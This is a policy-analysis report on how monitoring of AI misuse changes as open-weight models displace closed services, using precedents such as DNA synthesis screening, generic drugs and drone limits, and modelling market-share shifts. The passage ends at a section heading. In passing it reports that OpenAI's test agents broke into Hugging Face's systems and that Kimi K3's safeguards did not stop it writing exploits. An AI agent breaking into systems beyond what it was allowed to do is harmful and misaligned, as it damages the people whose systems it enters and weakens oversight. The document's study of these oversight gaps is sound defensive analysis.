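In a single month in 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. As the technology improved, the number of AI-generated abuse videos the charity found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

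These figures show that the problem is growing, but they are a poor measure of what the open release caused. They include only the material that analysts found, and analysts often can't tell which model made an image. Closed services can also fail to use the control they have. In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make sexualized pictures of real women and children from photographs on X. The company restricted the feature after governments protested.

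Governments have responded mainly with criminal law and duties for platforms. In February 2025, Britain announced plans to criminalize possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. Possessing the images was already illegal, so the change would let police act against someone who has the tool but has deleted the images or not yet made any. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to report such images, and requires them to remove the images within 48 hours of a report. Apple and Google have removed apps that digitally undress people in photographs, usually after journalists or researchers pointed them out. These measures can make the images harder to spread and the tools harder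 for casual users to find, but they don't recover the published weights.

Of the four cases, this one is closest to language models because the substitute was a set of published weights. But GLM-5.3 has roughly 750 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion. An image model from 2022 or 2023 was also good enough to do serious harm, so its users didn't need newer models. The same is true of some language-model misuse, such as writing scam messages, but a newer model still helps with breaking into a well-defended network.

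When someone shares an abusive image, a platform can also recognize it, remove it and report the account. But a language model can help plan an attack in a private conversation that no platform sees, and its text may leave no recognizable trace in the attack.

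## Past cases in which control held or moved

Cheap substitutes do not always end oversight. In server software, generic medicines, made-to-order DNA and consumer drones, some control survived or moved to a different layer, although in each case the controls have gaps that a determined person can exploit.

### Server software

In the early 1990s, a company that needed a server usually paid for a proprietary operating system, such as Sun Microsystems' Solaris. Linus Torvalds released a free substitute, Linux, in 1991, and volunteers released Apache, a free program for running websites, in 1995. Linux made up about a quarter of the server operating systems shipped in 1999, and Apache ran about 70% of websites by 2005. Sun was worth more than $200 billion in 2000, but Oracle bought it in 2010 for $7.4 billion.

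Paid software survived the spread of free software. Taboga, who treats this history as a precedent for open-weight models, points out that many customers had no engineers to run free software and wanted a supplier to call when it failed. Free web servers also helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and hosting. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to support it on its own cloud, and Amazon built a business on free programs it did not own. In Taboga's view, a company that controls a bottleneck, such as infrastructure or the customer relationship, gains when the products around it become cheap.

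A few companies now control much of that bottleneck. In mid-2025 Amazon took about 30% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. Anyone can copy Linux, but many of the machines that run it belong to these three companies. This helped oversight, because a cloud company can switch a customer off, whereas Sun could not see what its customers did with their servers and had no practical way to stop them.

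Cloud providers use this power narrowly. They act on reports of spam, malware, phishing pages and attacks launched from their machines, but they don't ordinarily look inside a customer's private databases. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files, so it depended on journalists to learn what the files contained.

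A customer who loses one host can also find another. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks, then returned on a smaller host. It needed enough capacity for millions of users, which few hosts were willing to provide. An attacker who needs only a handful of servers can find a host much sooner.

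### Generic medicines

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a modern medicine in the United States usually had to repeat the original maker's clinical trials, even after the patent had expired. The Hatch-Waxman Act removed that requirement. A generic maker now has to show that its product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in about the same way. Researchers usually test absorption by measuring levels of the drug in volunteers' blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's level to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%.

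Generic drugs accounted for 19% of prescriptions in 1984, 43% in 1996 and about 90% today. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in 2019 that generics sold for 39% less than the original drug when one company made them, and for over 95% less when six or more did.

When generic drugs arrived, the original makers lost control of prices, but oversight had never depended on those companies. Every drug maker, original or generic, needs FDA approval for each product and has to let inspectors into its factories. A doctor still has to prescribe the medicine and a pharmacist has to dispense it. The makers of closed AI models, by contrast, also do most of the checking.

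Inspection of drug plants was weakest in countries such as India and China, where price competition had pushed production. Congressional auditors reported in 2016 that the FDA might never have inspected about 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 foreign plants supplying the American market. In 2019 they found that the FDA often warned foreign plants up to 12 weeks before a visit, while its inspectors usually arrived at American plants unannounced. In 2013 an American subsidiary of the Indian company Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and agreed to pay $500 million, after a former employee exposed false test data. The FDA said in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

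Thin margins can also make it hard to enforce rules. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found shredded records at a plant in India owned by Intas, which made about half of America's supply of the cancer drug cisplatin. Intas stopped production, and by early 2023 hospitals were running short. Few other companies had found such a cheap drug worth making, and the FDA ended up allowing imports of a Chinese version it had not approved.

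Licensed intermediaries can also fail. Between 2006 and 2012, American pharmacies received about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, most made by three generic drug manufacturers. Most went through licensed distributors, doctors and pharmacists, many of whom ignored obvious signs of abuse. But distributors had to report their shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and states and cities later used those records to sue them.

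### Made-to-order DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. The supplier can check whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, the genetic material to build a poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and costs less than $1,000 today.

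DNA suppliers began to organize after a reporter used an invented company name in 2006 to have a short piece of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed faster, cheaper screening in which no human expert would review the results. Critics thought it less effective, and the two suppliers withdrew the proposal within months. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen every order, have an expert review suspicious matches and keep records for eight years. The US government published similar but voluntary guidance in 2010.

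The consortium's members have an estimated 80% of the market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened, according to Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organization. Yet Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right, because a few large companies make most of the sales and some small ones may screen without publicizing it. The count of suppliers matters more than market share for someone looking for a company that doesn't screen.

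Membership of the consortium does not guarantee effective screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus for a fictitious organization with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. IFP notes that biosecurity experts have argued over the methods of one such test, but that several unpublished studies also found inadequate screening across the industry.

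#### Who pays for screening

Falling DNA prices made screening a heavier burden for suppliers. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) explained that the cost of screening stays roughly fixed while the price of DNA falls, partly because someone with a doctorate has to interpret doubtful matches. Diggans and Leproust worked at Twist Bioscience, a supplier that screens, and warned that companies with thin margins had strong reasons not to screen.

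Software has since made the checks cheaper. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools for screening sequences. Customer checks now cost more than sequence checks. IFP cites a study in which checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the bill and the AI-assisted check 0.6% to 1.7%. Even the smaller cost puts a careful supplier at a disadvantage, because everyone benefits from preventing an attack, while a rival that skips the check can charge less.

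IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier, provided that attackers can't tell which ones screen and that suppliers report suspicious buyers. A simplified version of its model shows why reporting matters. Let p be the chance that an order gets through, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, either because the buyer gives up or because the police step in. A buyer who otherwise keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

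p / (p + r(1 − p))

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders, so the chance that an order gets through, p, is 0.28. If refusals never end the attempt, r is zero and the buyer is certain to succeed eventually. If half of refusals end the attempt, the buyer's chance of success falls to 44%. If half still do but only 20% of suppliers screen, the chance is 90%. And if the buyer can identify a supplier that doesn't screen, p is 1 and the other suppliers' screening makes no difference.

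The same reasoning applies to inference hosts. A host that refuses a request for malware and tells nobody mostly costs the attacker time.

#### The benchtop machine and the law

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory print DNA without ordering it. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines can make longer and longer sequences. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines. They also report that screening only whole genes is no longer enough, because of newer ways of assembling short fragments. IFP estimates that short fragments have up to five times as many makers as gene-length DNA.

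The United States acted on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), verify customers and report orders that raise concern. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

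The policy leaves out privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own, and encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The agency that must test the screening systems has received little extra money for the work.

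| Jurisdiction | Share of gene-length suppliers | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | No national rules; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| United States | 25% | Binding on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 |
| European Union | 11% | Proposed law covering all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | – | Voluntary guidance |
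| New Zealand | – | Proposed law, stalled |

The legal positions outside the United States come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), and the shares come from IFP. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules on DNA synthesis security. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and have the combined bill cover every supplier.

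American purchasing rules can still affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for US research grants. The grant rules give suppliers a reason to screen if they want universities as customers, but not if they sell only to private buyers. The list of certified suppliers may also help an attacker find those that aren't certified.

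### Consumer drones

For years, the main technical barrier to flying a consumer drone over an airport was software from one company, the Chinese manufacturer DJI. DJI made nearly 90% of the drones tracked in a recent American study, according to JDA Solutions' *ERAU’s team flags UAS risks; will White House DRONE DOMINANCE delay fixes???*.

DJI introduced its flight limits in 2013. Fortune (2015) described how a drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them. Owners could avoid the limits by building a drone from parts, choosing a different brand or buying software that disabled the limits, but most people had no reason to.

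DJI itself removed the flight limits, replacing them with warnings in several European countries from January 2024 and in the United States on 13 January 2025. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that American customers could then fly over airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires with only an alert in the app, though aviation law still applied. DJI (2025) explained that the limits had been a voluntary safety feature from when there were few drone rules, and that the operator should have final responsibility. No law had required the limits, so DJI could remove them with an app update.

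Warnings may do little to deter unauthorized drone flights. An earlier study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that systems meant to prevent such flights had little effect unless they strictly restricted what the drone could do, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on a different control, Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The rule covers all manufacturers, but it can only help the police find the operator, not stop a flight. The compliance deadline was September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024, according to DroneLife.

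Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity, is of little use if nobody receives the broadcast. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system for looking up a drone's registration, and in March it demonstrated a tool for local police at a conference. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

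Many owners hadn't complied either. JDA Solutions reports that only about half of the drones registered for commercial and similar use met the Remote ID rule by April 2025, and that sensors received most signals from within a mile. The figures come from a study at 43 airports and heliports, which AIAA's *FAA Study Led by Embry-Riddle Warns of Drone Flights above 400 Feet* (2025) also describes. The study tracked drones by their Remote ID signals, so it missed drones that weren't broadcasting, whose owners may be the most likely to break other rules.

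### What kept control in place

In medicine and DNA synthesis, the recipe is often public. Anyone can look up the formula of an old drug or the genome of the poliovirus, just as anyone can download open weights. But somebody has to manufacture every dose and every strand, so a supplier can refuse each order. People could copy songs and encryption programs without a supplier. Model weights are as easy to copy as songs, but a model needs hardware to produce each answer. An inference host therefore resembles a mail-order DNA company. Someone who buys a server for self-hosting is more like the owner of a benchtop DNA synthesizer, who needs a willing seller only once.

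Economies of scale helped most in server software, where large clouds attracted customers even though no law required anyone to use them. Large hosts have the same advantage with the biggest open-weight models, but not with small ones or with Stable Diffusion. Scale also attracts only people who want to save money or effort. Parler's users wanted a network with looser rules, and they came back when Parler found a new host.

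Licensing gives authorities leverage over a business because they can revoke the licence. A pharmacist who sells opioids without prescriptions can lose their career. Authorities lacked this leverage over many sellers of gun kits before 2022, because those sellers had no licence. Cloud providers and inference hosts generally need no special licence either, so whether they check their customers depends mostly on their own policies and what those customers want. The opioid shipments show that a licence is not enough when breaking the rules is profitable and the authorities are slow to act. Even then, required records made it possible to hold companies responsible later.

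Rules that cover every supplier stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Generic drug makers compete on price, but none can legally save money by skipping FDA approval. DNA suppliers can still save money by skipping customer checks. DJI bore flight limits that the law did not impose on its rivals. The US encryption rules had a similar weakness because they did not bind foreign companies.

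Such rules also need someone to enforce them. The FDA had authority over foreign drug plants it had never visited, and the FAA required signals that local police couldn't read. Inference hosts are easier to test in one respect, because an inspector can send a prohibited request from anywhere and see whether the host refuses. To find out whether the host also reports the customer, the inspector would need access to its records.

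## How long the shift could take

The eight past cases give a rough idea of how long a control lasts once people have a substitute for it. In the table below, "measured" entries are based on published dates or counts, and "judged" entries are estimates from weaker evidence.

| Old control | First adequate substitute | Years until it lost about half the activity | Years until a working replacement |
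|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for encryption | PGP, 1991 | About 9 (judged) | None complete after 35 (judged) |
| Napster's central index | Gnutella, 2000 | About 1.5 (measured) | 3 to 8: licensed music services (judged) |
| Serial numbers on guns | Kits, common by 2017 | Not reached by 2023, at 4% of traced guns (measured) | 5: federal rule on kits, partial (judged) |
| Hosted image generators | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Under 1 (judged) | 3 to 4: takedown laws, partial (judged) |
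| Paid server software | Apache, 1995 | Under 10 (measured) | About 15: large clouds (judged) |
| Original drug makers | Easier approval of generics, 1984 | About 15 (judged) | 0: the FDA already covered generic makers (measured) |
| Voluntary DNA screening | Suppliers that don't screen, by 2009 | Not reached, at about 20% of the market (judged) | 18: US rules in full from 2027, partial (judged) |
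| DJI's flight limits | Other brands and home-built drones, 2013 | Not reached before DJI dropped the limits (measured) | 11: Remote ID, partial (judged) |

Some entries depend heavily on how the old control is defined. The shift in encryption took nine years if the old control was the export licence, which the government largely gave up in 2000. If it was the police's ability to read messages on a wiretap, that control still covers more than half the activity after more than 30 years. The entry for image generators is little more than a guess.

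Eight cases are also too few to average, and four of them were chosen because the control failed. So we can't conclude from the table that most controls lose half their activity within 15 years. It does show that the time varies widely, even for things people can download. Napster and the hosted image generators lost half their activity within two years, but paid server software took much longer.

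### Two curves from one marketplace

Usage data for AI models are more direct evidence, though they cover less than two years. New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people are left to switch. A logistic curve describes this pattern. If s is the share that the old product still holds in week t, then

s = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the week in which the share passes 50% and k is the speed of the change. The quantity ln(s / (1 − s)) then falls by k every week, so two observations are enough to find k. A fall from 90% to 10% reduces that quantity by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, and so takes 4.39/k weeks.

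The table applies this to the share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Period | Share | ln(s / (1 − s)) | k per week | Time from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 (52 weeks) | 64% to 62% | 0.575 to 0.490 | 0.0017 | 2,660 weeks, or about 50 years |
| January to July 2026 (26 weeks) | 62% to 23% | 0.490 to −1.208 | 0.0653 | 67 weeks |

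The two estimates differ by a factor of 40. The longer one is sensitive to rounding because it rests on a change of two percentage points. If we use Taboga's token counts instead of the rounded percentages, it drops from about 50 years to 39.

Later weekly totals allow a rough test of the faster curve, which predicts that the four labs' share would fall to 16% in the week of 7 September. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that American models accounted for 21.8 trillion of 127 trillion tokens that week, or 17%. For the week of 5 October, the curve predicts 13%, and Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports 11% for American models. For the week of 16 November, the curve predicts 9%, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 19.21 trillion of 210 trillion tokens for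 American models, or 9%.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the November figure covers only the three American models among the top nine. One of those may be Nvidia's Nemotron, which has open weights. Models outside the top nine handled another 38% of the tokens, and if all of those were closed American models, the true share would be 47%. The September and October figures also seem to leave out some models, since the Chinese and American totals add up to less than two thirds of all tokens. The later data therefore fit both the faster curve and a fall that stopped in July.

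The share also depends heavily on one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which handled 65 trillion tokens in that November week. Without it, the three American models would have had 13% instead of 9%. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows the model at 77.8 trillion tokens in early December, down 28% in a week. That drop of about 30 trillion tokens was three times the weekly volume of Claude Opus 5.5.

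New customers outside the United States explain only part of the shift. Among American companies alone, Chinese models handled about 58% of OpenRouter tokens in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A logistic curve through those two points takes about 65 weeks to rise from 10% to 90%, almost the same as the fast estimate above.

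### A faster shift in tokens than in spending

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to AI labs. The gateway's figures for open-weight models come from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) and, for August, from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
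|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later given as 13% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

A curve through the April and July token shares takes about nine months to rise from 10% to 90%. It predicts 48% for August, but the actual share was higher, so the shift was faster than the curve implies. Some of the August jump may not be real, though, because the change in the April figure suggests that Vercel revised its data or its method. By 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%.

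Through July, the token and spending shares included only four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. So this traffic, like OpenRouter's, had not moved to self-hosting.

How far the shift has gone also depends on what we count. In June, open-weight models had 29% of the gateway's tokens but under 4% of its spending, and about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production. In August, Anthropic alone still took 64% of spending. Closed providers were losing cheap, high-volume work much faster than expensive work. Vercel credits Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 with almost all of the rise in open-weight spending in July, which suggests that customers had begun to use open-weight models for some of the expensive work too.

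These customers can also switch back. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that a model's half-life is now six weeks. When teams cut back on Claude Fable 5 in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

### How far the curves can take us

Published forecasts have had mixed success. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter had reached an "equilibrium" at roughly 30%. Within eight months, the share held by the four American labs' closed models had fallen to 23%, and open-weight models had probably taken most of the share they lost. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) predicted that an open-weight lab would soon be second by volume on the gateway, and DeepSeek was second a month later.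 This was much easier to predict because DeepSeek was already within two points of second place.

The logistic curve also assumes that the old product eventually loses its entire share. Taboga expects closed and open-weight models to coexist, as paid and free software have for three decades. If closed models were certain to keep 20% of OpenRouter's tokens, the shift would be nearly over, because their share had already fallen to 23% by July. Two observations aren't enough to determine whether such a minimum exists.

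OpenRouter handles under 1% of the market, and usage elsewhere is hard to measure. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen the large cloud providers break down their usage by type of model. The inference host Fireworks reports serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customer-customized models alone, compared with about 30 trillion a day across all of OpenRouter in November.

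For many companies, switching to open models takes more work than changing one line of code. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaints about open models were computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% complained about performance, so better models alone may not persuade these companies to switch.

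The fitted curves therefore suggest only that developers who can switch easily can move most of their tokens within about a year once good, cheap substitutes exist. They can't show how long the shift would take for banks, hospitals or people using a chatbot on their phones.

### What happens to the monitored share

The effect of the shift on oversight depends on the monitored share, which adds up the contributions of all the routes:

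monitored share = sum over routes of (share of use × fraction checked)

Suppose closed services handle 23% of use, inference hosts 60% and self-hosters 17%. The 23% comes from OpenRouter in July, and the other two figures are invented. If closed services check all their traffic and self-hosters check none, the monitored share is 23% plus 60% times the fraction that hosts check. That share is 29% (23 + 6) if hosts check 10% of their traffic and 71% (23 + 48) if they check 80%.

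The next table keeps the same ratio of hosting to self-hosting but changes the closed services' share, using the January and July figures and the fast curve's prediction for November.

| Closed services | Hosts | Self-hosting | Monitored share if hosts check 10% | Monitored share if hosts check 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 30% | 8% | 65% | 86% |
| 23% | 60% | 17% | 29% | 71% |
| 9% | 71% | 20% | 16% | 66% |

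If closed services lose 53 points of market share, the monitored share falls by only 20 points when hosts check most of their traffic, but by 49 when they check little. The fraction of traffic that hosts check therefore matters more than the exact speed of the shift, but it is also the number we know least about.

The assumption that closed services check all their traffic is generous. If they checked only 90%, the monitored share in the middle row would fall by about two percentage points.

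### How long a new capability stays monitored

The newest capabilities stay on closed services for the length of the capability lag, even if most other AI use has moved elsewhere, so average use can be a poor guide to them. A new hacking capability released on 1 January would stay there until May with a four-month lag, or until September with an eight-month lag.

The period can be shorter for a particular skill. For example, GLM-5.3 took two months to match Claude Mythos 5 at finding security flaws. A skilled attacker may download the new model at once, so the time it takes to catch up matters more for that attacker than how quickly other users adopt it.

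The lag could also shrink. Mozilla estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. But the length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months:

- The current difference is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings.
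- Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month.
- 0.8 / 0.075 is about 11 months.

This forecast is weak because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and other measures of the lag show no clear trend. But if it proved right, closed providers would lose their period of exclusive control, even if they kept most of their customers.

### Slow, middle and fast scenarios

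The scenarios below are judgments about how long closed providers will keep receiving at least half of customer spending on models. Spending indicates better than token counts which providers handle the demanding work, and closed providers clearly receive more than half of that spending today.

| Scenario | When closed providers fall below half of spending | What would show that it is under way |
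|---|---|---|
| Slow | After more than ten years, or never | Open-weight models level off below a fifth of spending on Vercel's gateway, and adoption by large companies stays near one in eight |
| Middle | In three to five years | Open-weight models pass a third of the gateway's spending during 2027, and large companies begin moving work as their contracts end |
| Fast | In one to two years | Open-weight models pass half of the gateway's spending in early 2027, and closed providers' total sales start to fall |

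In the slow scenario, the shift would resemble the spread of generic drugs, which took about 15 years to reach half of prescriptions. Price rises would make this scenario more likely, and Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. The fast scenario probably requires a popular chatbot or office program to switch to open weights, much as WhatsApp switched to encryption.

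The middle scenario looks most likely. Open-weight models' share of spending through Vercel's gateway more than tripled between June and August, which makes a shift that takes decades seem unlikely. But Vercel's customers can switch more easily than the companies that spend the most.

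## Controls on release, hosting and chips

If closed providers keep at least half of spending for another three to five years, governments and companies have about that long to build other controls. Several of these controls would apply before a user sends any request.

| Control | Who acts | What they check | What use it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and filtering before release | The developer, sometimes with a government institute | What the model can do | All use of that model, including self-hosting |
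| Gating and takedown | The repository | Who downloads the weights | New downloads from that repository |
| Customer checks and screening | Inference hosts and cloud companies | Who the customer is and, at a host, what they ask | Hosted models and rented machines |
| Export licences and location checks | Governments and chip makers | Who buys chips and where the chips are | Large deployments |

### The days before publication

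Three of 2026's strongest open-weight models were on sale for a week or two before their weights were due to be released. During such a gap, outsiders can test the model, and its developer can still change it or withhold the weights.

| Model | On sale (2026) | Weights public (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |
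| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

Government testers in Britain and the United States, UK AISI and CAISI, used the first of these gaps to test Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and neither had the power to delay the release.

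Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening. In the meantime, only vetted security partners would get the most sensitive hacking features, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. But Z.ai published the weights three days early, so the wait was no longer than Moonshot's for K3.

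A delay helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before it ends. Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. At an illustrative rate of half the remaining flaws every 30 days, volunteers would fix about 550 (22%) in 11 days and about 2,130 (88%) in 90 days.

A longer delay in releasing the weights might not lose the developer much money, because it is the model's only seller until then and no other host can undercut its price. The delay mainly hurts rival hosts and customers who need to run the model themselves.

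*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest hacking tools for as long as they sell them, while Z.ai's restriction lost most of its effect on the day the weights came out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

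Developers have no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under a voluntary system, attackers can therefore download whatever the least cautious of the capable developers chooses to publish. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which a developer would have to show that a more capable model's risks are under control before opening it further.

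### Removing dangerous training material

Moonshot changed the model itself before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, the company had noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

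Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released one on 81%.

The released model therefore fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. But an attacker can narrow the gap by trying more times. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the scores would imply a 54% chance of success per attempt for the unfiltered model and 43% for the released one. The released model would then need between four and five attempts to reach 90.5%, instead of three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, and extra attempts help little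 with those the model can't solve.

An attacker can also choose a different model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score available from these downloadable models from 90.5% to 85.7%, a drop of 4.8 points rather than the full 9.5.

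Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is clearer than most developers offer, but the level of capability it permits rises as closed models improve. It also compares a model that nobody can withdraw with models whose providers can ban users. Anyone can test the published weights, but outsiders can't check how much the filtering reduced the model's hacking ability because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version.

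Removing hacking material also makes a model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights help organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, and much of that work takes the same skills as an attack. Hugging Face needed a model with those skills when OpenAI's agents broke in. Government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest Claude models, so it turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Stack.

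The method may work better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology depends partly on specialized facts that a developer can leave out, while hacking grows out of general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, after removing the documents most relevant to biological threats. The models knew much less about such threats, while their other abilities hardly changed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

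None of these measures is permanent. Refusals added to a finished model are the least durable, since anyone with the weights can remove them. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Knowledge left out of the training data is harder to add later, and safeguards in the filtered biology models held up better under retraining than those added to other models after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so filtering offers less protection against a person who already has the right documents.

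### Licence terms

A licence can impose conditions that apply after a model is published. Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3, described earlier, could apply to big cloud providers that host the model, but not to smaller hosts or self-hosters. It also doesn't cover the smaller and more often downloaded Flash version of GLM-5.3, which is under the ordinary MIT licence, according to noze.

Enforcing the condition is harder than writing it, because Z.ai would have to notice a breach and sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. A licence is more useful against a company that has assets and wants to obey the law.

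Z.ai could instead have written a licence that required every commercial host, whatever its size, to verify customers and screen requests. That would cover more of the risk than reviewing only the few largest hosts. It would give small hosts a legal reason to check, at least in countries where Z.ai could sue.

### Gating and takedown at repositories

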